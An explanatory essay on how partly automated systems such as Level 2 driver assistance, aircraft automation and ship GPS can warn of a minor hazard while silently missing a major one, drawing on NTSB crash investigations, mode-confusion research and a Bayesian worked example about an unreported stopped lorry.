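# Human supervision of automated systems that report only part of a hazard

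## How a system can report a small hazard and leave out a larger one

Partly automated systems do part of a task while a person, the supervisor, watches them and steps in when they fail. Examples include cars that steer themselves on motorways, autopilots, software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans, and delivery robots with remote operators. Most of these systems also issue warnings. A correct warning can still mislead if it is a partial report, which covers one hazard in a scene (the minor hazard) but omits another that matters more (the major hazard).

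A driver might be travelling at 70 mph on a motorway at night in a partially automated car when a chime sounds and an icon on the instrument panel marks debris in the lane 75 metres ahead, perhaps a strip of tyre that could damage the underside. A lorry is stopped in the same lane 75 metres beyond the debris with its lights off, and the car gives no warning of it. The driver, who has looked up at the chime, has to judge whether the system has missed the lorry or has detected it and not reported it. She will reach the debris in a little over two seconds and the lorry in under five.

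The lorry in the example is invented, but cars on partial automation do drive into stopped vehicles. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in September 2026 into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five such crashes that killed three people. The best documented cases are two fatal crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both. According to its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the San Antonio car gave its driver two alerts in the last 30 seconds, both about his eyes being off the road. Investigators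 found no sign of any alert about the Honda stopped in his lane.

### From the sensor to the display

Before a supervisor learns of a hazard, the system must sense, detect and classify it, predict a conflict, apply a warning rule and display the warning. The system can miss or discard a large hazard, such as a lorry, at any of these stages.

First, the sensors may not detect the larger hazard. The Mach-E has one mid-range radar, four short-range radars and a forward camera behind the windscreen. An unlit lorry may be outside the headlight beam, behind another vehicle or over a crest, while the debris is close enough to be lit. Ford's manual warns that the collision-avoidance systems have limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night.

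Detection means separating an object from the background of the raw signal, which is harder when the object is a stopped vehicle. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects, but it also picks up echoes from stationary ones such as bridges, signs and barriers. Software that discards stationary echoes to keep the car from braking for every overpass can also discard the echo from a stopped lorry.

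Classification assigns the object a type and usually a degree of confidence. A system might classify the flat back of a lorry as part of a bridge. On the Mach-E, the confidence score for the combined radar and camera signal runs from 0 to 5, and only a 5 permits automatic emergency braking. Classification can also change from moment to moment, as it did in the automated Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

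Next the software forecasts whether the paths of the car and the object will meet. The usual measure is time to collision, the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. An error about the road's curve or the lorry's lane can make the software forecast that the car will pass the lorry safely.

The car then applies its warning rule, which can leave out the lorry even when it works as its designers intended. Suppose the car warns when time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds. At 70 mph it covers about 31 metres a second, so the debris is 2.4 seconds away and triggers the chime, while the lorry, at 4.8 seconds, does not. The lorry will not trigger the chime until about the moment the car reaches the debris.

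Some rules exclude whole classes of object. NTSB found that above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control (the part of BlueCruise that manages speed and following distance) does not slow for a stationary vehicle, even when the sensors have detected it. The rule counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it moving, so it would exclude a lorry that was already standing when they detected it, but not one that braked to a halt in their view. Ford chose this design to avoid false alarms, since sudden braking for a misread road sign endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the exclusion. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) describes the same design choice but puts the threshold at 62 mph. The rule governs braking by the cruise control. Collision warning and emergency braking are separate functions with their own conditions,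 so a supervisor may face several rules at once.

At the last stage, the display, an alert that the software has requested may wait behind another alert, or not appear if the panel has room for only one. It may also appear too late to be useful.

### Four explanations for one silence

For the supervisor's purposes these losses reduce to four explanations:

- **Not sensed.** No usable signal from the lorry reached the system.
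- **Not recognised.** The signal arrived, but the software did not pick out a vehicle from it.
- **Screened out.** The software recognised the lorry and then either rated it unimportant or applied a rule that excludes it.
- **Held back.** A warning was due, and something suppressed, delayed or crowded it out.

The Philadelphia crash may have gone through all four in two seconds. The Mach-E's BlueCruise module saved data five times a second for the two seconds before the car struck a stationary Hyundai Elantra. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the log contains only one vehicle, a moving car 71 metres ahead and more than 4 metres to the right. The NTSB thinks this was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. The module calculated a time to collision of 7.3 seconds for this car, although it was leaving the lane. The Elantra is missing from both log entries,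 although it was closer, at about 64 metres, and directly in the Mach-E's path.

The car tracks several objects at once, but the module records only the lead vehicle, so the Elantra's absence from those two entries cannot show that the car was not tracking it. The later entries are stronger evidence. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, the module recorded "no vehicle", the value it uses when the system detects nothing within 150 metres, although the Elantra was then between roughly 50 and 20 metres away. A still from the forward camera, saved one second before impact, shows a car in the lane about 30 metres ahead. The camera had captured the Elantra, so the failure at that moment was probably in recognition rather than sensing.

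At 0.4 seconds before impact, the log first shows a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0. The car did not brake. The software requested a collision warning within the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. The module does not record whether a requested alert is carried out, so nobody knows whether the driver heard it.

A driver could not have told these moments apart, except perhaps in the final fifth of a second. A supervisor sees only the output of the chain, so information lost at any stage leaves the same gap. The gap doesn't necessarily mean there is a fault that a self-check might catch. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reported that Ford told CNN the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is the company's defence, and the NTSB did criticise how Ford had implemented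 the system, but the two positions are compatible. A system in working order can still produce a silent failure, in which it neither deals with a hazard nor gives a warning.

A driver who clearly sees a lorry in her lane should brake, whatever the reason the system has not reported it. The reason matters when she is unsure what she is looking at. The San Antonio driver told police that he believed a vehicle was stopped in the lane but did not see it clearly. Someone in that position may be tempted to treat the lack of a warning as evidence that the way is clear. It would be some evidence of safety if the software had recognised the vehicle and correctly forecast that the car would pass it, for example because it stood on the hard shoulder, but not if the software had never sensed or recognised the vehicle or had excluded it by rule. Being reassured in those latter cases is over-trust, which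 means relying on the system more than its performance in that situation justifies.

The remedy also depends on why the system left out the lorry. If the lorry is out of sensor range, slowing down helps because it leaves more time once the lorry comes within range. Slowing down may do little if the software cannot recognise the lorry, and the driver should then expect the same failure with every similar vehicle for the rest of the night. If a speed-dependent rule has excluded the lorry, slowing below the threshold removes the exclusion, although the Ford's response would still depend on the sensors' confidence level.

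When a system warns late rather than not at all, the natural mistake is to wait for the warning. Under the 2.5-second rule supposed above, the warning about the lorry would sound when the car was 78 metres away. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which drivers who had glanced away only briefly took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. A driver who responded that quickly and braked as hard as a car like the Mach-E typically can on a dry road would need about 97 metres to stop from 70 mph, so she would hit the lorry at a little over 40 mph.

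### What the supervisor is there to do

Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists five roles for the human, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. For the driver, this means choosing where to use the automation, setting its speed and following distance, watching it, taking over when it goes wrong, and adjusting her expectations afterwards. The debris warning reaches her while she is monitoring, but how well she interprets it depends a good deal on what she learned on earlier drives.

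The same review reproduces a ten-step scale of automation that treats selective reporting as an ordinary design option. At step 7, the computer acts and then informs the human "as necessary"; at step 8, it informs her only if she asks; at step 9, only if it "decides" to. The scale describes how machines choose and carry out actions, so it applies only loosely to hazard warnings, but it shows that a system may omit information because somebody designed it to.

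SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible for watching the road, which includes detecting hazards and noticing when the automation fails. A Level 2 car can therefore fail to report a lorry and still meet the definition.

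NHTSA collected 32 crash reports and 2,004 non-crash reports on Ford vehicles with BlueCruise or a related hands-on system. In a recurring type of non-crash report, cruise control did not slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, and owners often described this as unexpected. Some of them may have misjudged a limitation of the system. Others may have experienced mode confusion, believing the car was in a mode that gave the driver different duties.

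The driver needs situation awareness to do her part, a concept that the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley set out in 1995. Its three levels are perceiving what is in the scene, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) illustrates them with a parked sports car. A driver perceives that the car's front wheel is turned, comprehends that the car might pull out, and projects that she may have to brake.

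With a stopped vehicle, the hard part is often comprehension, the middle level of awareness. A driver can perceive a shape or a pair of tail lights ahead without realising that they are not moving. The NTSB reasoned that in San Antonio the main cue that the Honda was stopped would have been looming, the growth of its image as the gap closed, and that a driver who looks up for a fraction of a second sees very little of it. The driver had looked ahead for about one of the last five seconds. Automation does not always reduce awareness. De Winter and colleagues note that drivers with a reason to stay attentive are sometimes more aware with automation than without it, probably because they have attention to spare.

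### What it means for the system to "understand" the scene

Saying that a car "understands" or is "aware of" an object does little harm as long as the words refer to things that somebody could check. Here, a system is aware of an object to the extent that it detects the object, predicts what will happen between the object and itself, and acts on the prediction by braking, steering or warning. One test is to imagine the same scene without the lorry. If the system's internal record, forecasts and output would all be the same, it was not aware of the lorry in any sense that could help the driver. If only the output would be the same, the information about the lorry was lost at a later stage, either in the rule that determines the output or in the display.

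Awareness under this definition does not imply experience, comes in degrees, and can differ from one object to another. At 70 mph, Ford's cruise control can detect a stationary vehicle and take no action, which meets one part of the definition and fails another. The same car may meet all three parts for the vehicle in the next lane. So "the car understands the road" is too general a statement to rely on. A person who spots a strip of tyre on the road ahead would normally grasp that a lorry behind it is the greater danger. A supervisor can't assume from the definition that software that detects the tyre has made that comparison, or has detected the lorry at all.

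The driver's judgement about the lorry therefore depends on work done before and after the drive as well as during it. She has to know what the system can report in each mode. When the chime sounds, she has to consider what a warning of debris implies about the rest of the road, and keep looking for hazards beyond the debris. She can check the display for signs of what the system has detected and, if it can answer questions, ask it. Then she has to decide whether to intervene, often before she has resolved any of this. The people who test the system have more time. They can stage scenes with known hazards and record which ones it reports. They can also examine its internal workings, for instance with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to find out whether a model's internal activity contains particular information, such as the presence of a lorry that it never reported.

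## Finding out what the system can report and which mode it is in

The driver can do part of this work before she sets off. For each kind of hazard she might meet, she needs to know whether the car has a message for it, when that message is active, and what changes when the car switches modes. Otherwise she can't interpret the car's silence about the lorry. A car with no message for a stopped lorry at 70 mph will be silent whether or not one is there, so its silence doesn't change the odds that there is a lorry ahead (see the next section).

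### Listing the hazards

A driver does best to start from a written list of the hazards she expects on her route, such as a stopped vehicle, debris, a pedestrian or a car cutting in, rather than from the car's features. If she reads the manual feature by feature, she may never notice that none of the features covers a lorry standing in her lane. With the list, she can check each hazard against the stated operating limits, which are the speeds, light, weather and types of road in which the maker expects a function to work. Beside each hazard she notes the message, the function that issues it, the conditions that function needs, and what she must do if no message comes.

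For the Ford that crashed in San Antonio, the accurate entry for "stopped vehicle" at 70 mph in the dark would have been "may warn; do not count on it". Above 65 mph, the cruise control excludes stationary vehicles, and the collision warning and emergency braking also have limits.

Next she sorts the gaps into hazards that the system cannot detect and hazards that it detects but does not announce. The manual's wording often helps. "May not detect" suggests a limit of the sensors or recognition software, while "does not respond to" or "is inactive above" suggests a rule. Sensing limits vary with conditions, so daylight or a clean camera may remove them. A rule is easier to plan around once she knows of it, because it applies at the same threshold every time.

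Many entries will stay blank because the documents don't give enough information to fill them. Ford's manual omits the 65 mph exclusion, so even a careful reader would not have learned of it. Treating a blank as "no message" is the cautious choice. Crash investigations and independent tests, such as the lane-keeping audit described later, can fill some blanks.

For each mode, she notes in the last column which messages stop and which duties return to her. In many cars, steering assistance can drop out while cruise control keeps managing the speed, so she has to steer again. Silence can also mean different things in different modes, and a car that offers both SAE Level 2 and Level 3 can be equally quiet in each. At Level 3, the car monitors the road and alerts her when she needs to take over. At Level 2, she has to monitor the road herself, even when the car gives no alert.

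The list also goes out of date. In a survey of airline pilots published in 1992, 54 reports concerned cockpit computers that rejected the pilots' entries, most often because the airline was running three slightly different versions of the software at once. A car that receives over-the-air updates can also change between drives.

### How a supervisor loses track of the mode

That survey was by the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who did much to establish mode confusion as a subject of study. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) collected their early studies of "glass cockpits", in which electronic displays and a flight management computer replace most of the dials. One paper from it appeared in 1995 as *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*, a title adapted from the sort of question pilots ask about their automation.

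Earlier research on mode errors dealt mostly with simple devices such as word processors. A user who forgot the mode did no harm until she pressed a key, because the machine changed only in response to her. A flight management computer can change mode on its own and then fly the aircraft for a long time without further input. A pilot supervising it can therefore make an error by doing nothing, as can a driver who waits for a warning her car won't give.

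Part of the trouble is the number of modes. The pilots in these studies had at least five automatic ways to change altitude, and had to know how each worked and how to switch between them. The computer also changed modes on its own, either when the aircraft reached a target or to protect it from an unsafe state. In the survey, 28 reports described surprises of this kind. Most often, a pilot had set a rate of climb or descent, the airspeed drifted out of range, and the computer reverted to another mode, which could change the vertical speed dramatically.

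Feedback about the active mode was often weak. In one aircraft, pilots entered vertical speed and flight-path angle through the same display, and the mode determined whether the computer treated the number as a speed or an angle. A descent of 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same on the display as a descent of 2.5 degrees.

A crew can also switch on a mode by accident, and Sarter and Woods give the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore as an example. In the aircraft's Open Descent mode, the engines went to idle and the computer ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. A pilot could select this mode deliberately, but it also came on if he entered a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one entered before. This seems to have happened at Bangalore. The pilot probably didn't expect the mode to change, so he had little reason to check the mode display,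 and the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

Pilots use the term "automation surprise" for events like this, in which the system does something that its supervisor neither commanded nor expected. These events happened on more than a few early aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted the ATA, the US airlines' trade association, calling for near-term action against "commonly occurring" mode errors.

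### A wrong model or missing information

Sarter and Woods attribute these problems to two causes: a faulty mental model, in which the supervisor misunderstands what a mode does or when it changes, and an interface that does not make the current state plain. A driver who thinks her cruise control brakes for parked cars at any speed has a faulty mental model, which a bigger icon won't correct. If she understands the cruise control but hasn't noticed that it has switched off, the problem is the interface, and more training won't help her much.

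The survey gives some support for treating the two separately. It went to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots, and 135 replied. Among pilots new to glass cockpits, 54 per cent agreed that there were modes or features they did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown a glass cockpit before. Experience made less difference to surprises, with 72 per cent of the newcomers and 42 per cent of the others agreeing that the automation still surprised them. An earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots by Earl Wiener had a similar result. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 per cent still met surprises, but only about 20 per cent said there were modes or features they did not understand.

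So a pilot can apparently learn the system and still lose track of what it is doing, but the evidence is thin. Only 19 of the 737 pilots had previous glass-cockpit experience, and pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply. Some of the experienced pilots may also have had gaps in their knowledge without realizing it, in which case wrong models caused more of the surprises than the answers suggest.

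Sarter and Woods avoided this last difficulty by watching what pilots did in a simulator. They had 20 airline pilots fly a mission containing events that would show what they knew, and questioned them during quiet periods and afterwards. When the pilots had to abort a take-off, 65 per cent were unaware that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, and so did not disconnect it. Four of the 20 managed the automation entirely correctly, but one of them said he had just followed the standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing.

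In the debriefing, 15 per cent of the pilots who had missed the automatic throttle could describe the mode settings correctly. They knew the facts but had not used them at the time, which Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. This complicates the division into two causes, because a supervisor may pass a written test on the system and have an indicator in front of her, yet fail to connect what she knows with what it shows when she has seconds to act.

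Pilots also need to know when to expect an indication, because otherwise they can't notice that it is missing. Only five of the 20 knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing, had become available. Drivers likewise need to know when to expect a warning.

### What drivers do with Level 2 cars

Road studies have found similar confusion in cars. Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 drivers using a partially automated car in ordinary traffic on a public highway. The drivers often switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls. Sometimes they believed it was still on when they had become responsible for the main driving tasks. Wilson and colleagues attribute the confusion partly to a lack of cues about mode changes and the current mode. This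 is the same missing-information problem, except that the drivers caused the transition themselves without knowing it.

The car had a sensor in the steering wheel to detect the driver's hands, but the drivers' behaviour indicated that the sensor did not measure their engagement adequately. They were less engaged with the automation on, although they reported no difference in workload or safety. A sample of 21 is enough to show that this kind of mistake happens in real traffic, but too small to show how often it happens per thousand miles.

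*Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an on-road study of a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode, sorted video of the drivers' behaviour into recurring themes. It found mode error, complacency and over-trust, and similarly concluded that the car did not properly support drivers in their new job of monitoring. This method, too, is better at showing what goes wrong than how often.

Drivers report little difficulty knowing which mode their car is in. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues surveyed users of such cars online. The average answer to whether they always knew when the car was in its partially automated mode was 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. The users may well have been right most of the time, but a driver who has accidentally switched the automation off without noticing would give the same confident answer. A questionnaire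 is therefore a poor way to find mode confusion, and observations of drivers should count for more.

Drivers can also have wrong mental models of driver assistance systems. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of research, found that drivers had a limited understanding of what the systems could do and of their own responsibilities, and so overestimated the systems. Using one may encourage this. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) starts from the concern that a car which controls its own speed and direction for long periods can give the impression that it drives itself.

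### The Royal Majesty

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in June 1995 is a clear example of supervisors misunderstanding a system's state. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea pushing the ship west. More than 30 hours later, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where the officers believed they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

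The receiver signaled the change with a series of chirps that lasted one second in all. Its small screen then continuously showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", meaning that it had no valid satellite solution. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch spent most of his time. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

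Nothing changed at the console. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the mark because its makers had expected a receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or an unchanging position. The autopilot therefore treated the receiver's position estimates as satellite fixes, and the map display kept showing the ship on its planned track.

The autopilot's alarm for bad position data also did not sound. It compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they had the same errors and continued to agree. The inventory would therefore list a message for a GPS position that jumped, but none for one that slowly drifted.

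The crew's experience gave them more reason to take this silence as a sign that the GPS was working. On earlier voyages it had often lost its signal for a few minutes, and the officers had learned to recognise this by the alarm and by the map jumping about. This time the alarm didn't sound and the map didn't jump, so the NTSB thinks they probably saw no reason to doubt the GPS. It says the officers inverted primary and backup by relying on the backup alarm instead of reading the primary indication, the codes on the receiver.

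The officers could infer from the silent alarm only that two calculations agreed. The hourly positions they plotted by hand added nothing, because those also came from the GPS. To check the GPS, they needed a source that shared no inputs with it, and they had several. The ship's Loran-C receiver, which finds position from radio stations on land, gave the correct position where the ship grounded. The ship also had a depth alarm, but it was set at zero instead of the usual 3 metres. At the usual setting, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

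The view from the ship did not match the map either. The lookouts reported red lights that did not belong on the planned route and, later, blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He had also failed to find a buoy that should have been there, yet told the captain he had seen it. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

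Both causes of mode confusion contributed. The officers testified that they knew what the two codes meant and had seen them before, so better training on the codes would have changed little. At the place where they worked, they lacked information about the receiver's state. The NTSB also thinks they probably did not know the alarm could miss this kind of failure, which is a gap in their mental model.

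### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crew of the Royal Majesty heard too little. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. The crews received several alerts, but none of those that investigators list indicated the most dangerous thing the aircraft was doing.

Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. In the version Boeing first delivered, MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the high reading persisted, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. On both flights the left sensor gave false high readings, about 20 degrees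 above the right sensor's in the Indonesian aircraft and 59 degrees above in the Ethiopian one.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists the alerts and other cues the crews had. The captain's control column shook, which warns of an approaching stall. Other alerts indicated that the left and right instruments disagreed about airspeed and altitude, and the Ethiopian crew also received a master caution. The instruments did disagree, because of the faulty sensor. The same fault caused the repeated nose-down trim, which the pilots had to discover from the turning trim wheel, the growing force on the column and the aircraft's movement.

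A crew could have inferred from the alerts that something on the left side was giving bad data, but nothing in them pointed to the stabiliser. The timing of the automatic trim was a better clue, because the trim returned five seconds after each correction and could not operate while the flaps were out. On the Indonesian flight, the crew had the flaps extended for almost two minutes. When they retracted them, the automatic trim started again and came back more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pattern is plain in the recorded data, but to recognise it in flight, a pilot would have needed to know the rule and have attention to spare.

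The crew on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight had the same fault and found a way to stop the nose-down movements. After several of them, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off for good. This test isolated the cause better than any of the alerts had. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system. The NTSB's account doesn't include the trim problem among the things he reported, so the engineer may have received only a partial report.

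Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS acted when it shouldn't, by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. But the test did not simulate the false sensor reading that could set MCAS off, so it left out the shaking column and the other alerts. Boeing assumed, in line with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that pilots would recognise the movement and promptly take the right action. The pilots on the two accident flights and the earlier Indonesian flight did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It compared this with Air France flight 447, lost over the Atlantic in 2009, whose crew received a succession of failure messages that did not let them connect the problem to the procedure they needed.

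### Which remedies help

Better mode displays help when the problem is missing information. The Royal Majesty is a good example, because its officers had responded to the loud alarm on earlier voyages and missed only the quiet indication. The NTSB concluded that a connected external alarm, or an internal one that somebody had to silence, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. It also called for systems that compare positions from independent receivers and alert the crew when the positions differ.

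But more alarms can make the other problem worse. A control column that shakes throughout a flight is also a persistent alarm, and on the 737 MAX it competed for the crew's attention with what mattered most. After those crashes, the NTSB asked for tools that rank failure indications by priority and help the crew see which action to take first. Sarter and Woods had suggested signalling mode changes by sound or touch, since the supervisor's eyes are often busy, and displaying a history of what the automation has done. They did not test these ideas, and wrote in 1993 that researchers had "barely begun" the work needed to give practical advice. The UK government review still recommends feedback through more than one sense for cars.

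Reducing the number of modes should help with both causes, because it leaves the supervisor less to learn and less to keep track of. But customers want different functions, and a setting that saves fuel in one situation wastes it in another. Supervisors sometimes simplify the system for themselves. In the simulator, pilots with less glass-cockpit experience tended to use one mode for everything, even where another would have suited the situation better. A driver who sticks to the one mode she knows well will also sometimes use a less suitable mode, but the disadvantage is probably small on a motorway.

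Training is the obvious remedy for a wrong model. Experienced pilots in the survey reported far fewer modes that they didn't understand, which fits with this, but inert knowledge limits what lessons can achieve. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had three weeks of on-the-job training and no examination. He learned by watching and using the equipment in routine conditions, so he had probably had little practice with its failures. Sarter and Woods argue that operators have to rehearse rare, awkward situations in training because well-made automation handles the common ones.

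Even then, a crew may be unable to recover, as the Ethiopian crash shows. Nine days after the Indonesian accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to turn off the electric trim with the cutout switches and leave it off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But they had not yet corrected the nose-down trim, so they had to pull hard on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was evidently working again, and MCAS trimmed the nose down once more.

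Designers can also make the system refuse a doubtful command, or require everyone's consent before a change takes effect. Sarter and Woods are sceptical because the system would have to work out what the supervisor intended, and if it could not, it would have to query almost every action, often at the worst moment. Requiring consent also gives people back some of the work that the automation was meant to remove.

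In formal checking, engineers write a system's mode logic as a set of states and transitions before anyone uses the system, then state a rule such as "the receiver never enters dead reckoning without a change on the console". A program searches every combination of states the model can reach for one that breaks the rule. This is useful for finding rare sequences that a tester would be unlikely to try. On the Royal Majesty, however, each maker's unit largely did what its designers intended, and the fault lay in what each maker had assumed about the other's unit, so a check of either unit alone might have found nothing wrong. The NTSB recommended a related but less mathematical method, failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers go through each possible failure and trace its consequences. It thought that analysing the whole bridge system this way would probably have exposed the weaknesses.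 The NTSB made that judgement after the accident, although the weaknesses were simple ones.

Analysing a system's logic cannot establish what people will notice. It can prove that a trim wheel turns whenever the stabiliser moves, but not that a pilot will notice the wheel turning while the column is shaking and two instruments disagree. Finding that out requires testing pilots in a simulator with every alert that the fault would produce. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about what pilots will notice. A carmaker that wants to know whether drivers notice when the steering assistance drops out should likewise run the test with the debris chime sounding.

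## Working out what a minor warning says about the rest of the scene

Once the driver knows which mode she is in and roughly what the car can report in it, she can start to interpret a particular warning. The chime for the debris is some evidence that there is no lorry, but less than it seems. A camera that has just picked out a strip of tyre at night is probably not caked in mud, so the driver may quickly infer that the car would have seen a lorry too. The worked example below uses invented numbers to show how much weaker this evidence is than it seems.

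### Bayes' rule and the missing lorry

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, and it is easiest to use with odds. Suppose a lorry is standing in the lane in 2% of scenes like this one, a motorway at night with debris ahead. The odds of a lorry are then 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. To account for a piece of evidence, the driver multiplies these odds by the ratio of the chance of getting that evidence if a lorry is there to the chance of getting it if no lorry is there. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

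Suppose also that the car's perception is good 87% of the time and degraded, perhaps by dirt or rain, the other 13%. When perception is good, the car flags debris and lorries 95% of the time each. When it is degraded, the car flags debris 60% of the time and lorries 20% of the time. The car never reports a lorry that isn't there. Within each state, whether the car flags the debris is independent of whether it flags the lorry.

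The first step is to consider only the silence about the lorry, ignoring the chime. If a lorry is there, the probability of silence is 0.87 × 0.05 + 0.13 × 0.80 = 0.1475. If there is no lorry, the car is certain to be silent about one. The silence therefore changes the odds of a lorry from 1:49 to 0.1475:49, or about 1:332, and the probability falls from 2% to 0.30%.

The debris warning makes it more likely that the car's perception is good. The car flags the debris in 0.87 × 0.95 + 0.13 × 0.60 = 0.9045 of these scenes, including the 0.8265 in which its perception is also good. After a debris warning, the chance of good perception therefore rises from 87% to 0.8265 ÷ 0.9045, or 91.4%. With these new weights, the chance that the car would stay silent about a lorry that is there becomes 0.9138 × 0.05 + 0.0862 × 0.80, or about 0.115. If the car is silent about a lorry, the odds that one is there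 are then about 1 to 427, a probability of 0.23%.

So nearly all of the drop in the probability of a lorry comes from the silence, and the chime lowers that probability only from 0.30% to 0.23%. The chime can't lower it much further because a degraded system still flags debris 60% of the time. Even if the chime proved that perception was good, the probability would fall only to 0.10%, since a good system misses one lorry in twenty.

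A missing debris warning would be more informative than a chime. If the driver sees the debris and the car doesn't warn her about it, the chance that the car's perception is degraded rises from 13% to 54%, and the probability of an unreported lorry is 0.93%, four times what it is after a chime.

All this assumes that the car can report a stationary lorry. If a rule excludes stationary vehicles at this speed, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 2%, no matter how many strips of tyre the car has found.

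### Adding what the driver sees

Although both are small, the difference between 0.23% and 2% matters once the driver has some evidence of her own. Suppose she glimpses a dark shape ahead that she would be 50 times more likely to see if a lorry were there than if the lane were clear. If the probability of a lorry was 0.23%, it rises to about 10% (odds of 1 to 427 become 50 to 427). If it was 2%, it rises to about 50% (odds of 1 to 49 become 50 to 49).

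She should slow down in either case, because a one-in-ten chance of a lorry in the lane is far too high to ignore at 70 mph. The car's silence matters more when her impression is fainter. If she were only five times as likely to see the shape with a lorry there as without one, the probabilities would be about 1% and 9%, and she might well dismiss a 1% chance.

Usually she won't be sure which case she is in. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in ten that the car has a rule excluding stationary lorries. The probability of a lorry is 0.41% instead of 0.23% before the glimpse, and 17% instead of 10% after it. That modest doubt about the rule outweighs everything she gained from the chime, which is a good reason to put effort into the list of reportable hazards before the drive.

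The 95% success rate is an average over all lorries, so it may be too high for the unlit one she may have glimpsed. If a car with good perception misses half of unlit lorries, the probability after the glimpse is about 35%. Whatever makes a lorry hard for her to see may also make it hard for the camera to detect, so the car's silence is weakest as evidence in the scenes where she would most like to use it.

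### When the minor warning is good evidence

A warning of one hazard is evidence about another to the extent that the car needs the same things to work to report both. Suppose the chime had been for a stationary car in the next lane, 150 metres ahead. To report it, the car would have needed working sensors at that range, software that recognised a stopped vehicle in the dark, and a rule that let the warning through. It needs most of the same things to report the lorry, so its silence about the lorry would be fairly reassuring. That silence would not be proof, though, because software that forecasts paths can put an object in the wrong lane.

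A strip of tyre 75 metres away has much less in common with the lorry. It is half as far off and may be in the headlights. The car might detect it with the camera alone, in which case the chime is no evidence that the radar is working. Different software may also recognise debris on the road surface and the back of a trailer. In the example, if the car flagged debris equally often in both states, the driver would learn nothing from the chime and the figure would stay at 0.30%.

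Timing can also make the car's silence about the lorry uninformative. Under the 2.5-second warning rule supposed earlier, no warning about the lorry is due yet when the chime sounds for the debris. Even a perfect system would not yet have warned the driver about a lorry ahead, so the 2% figure stays the same until she has almost reached the debris.

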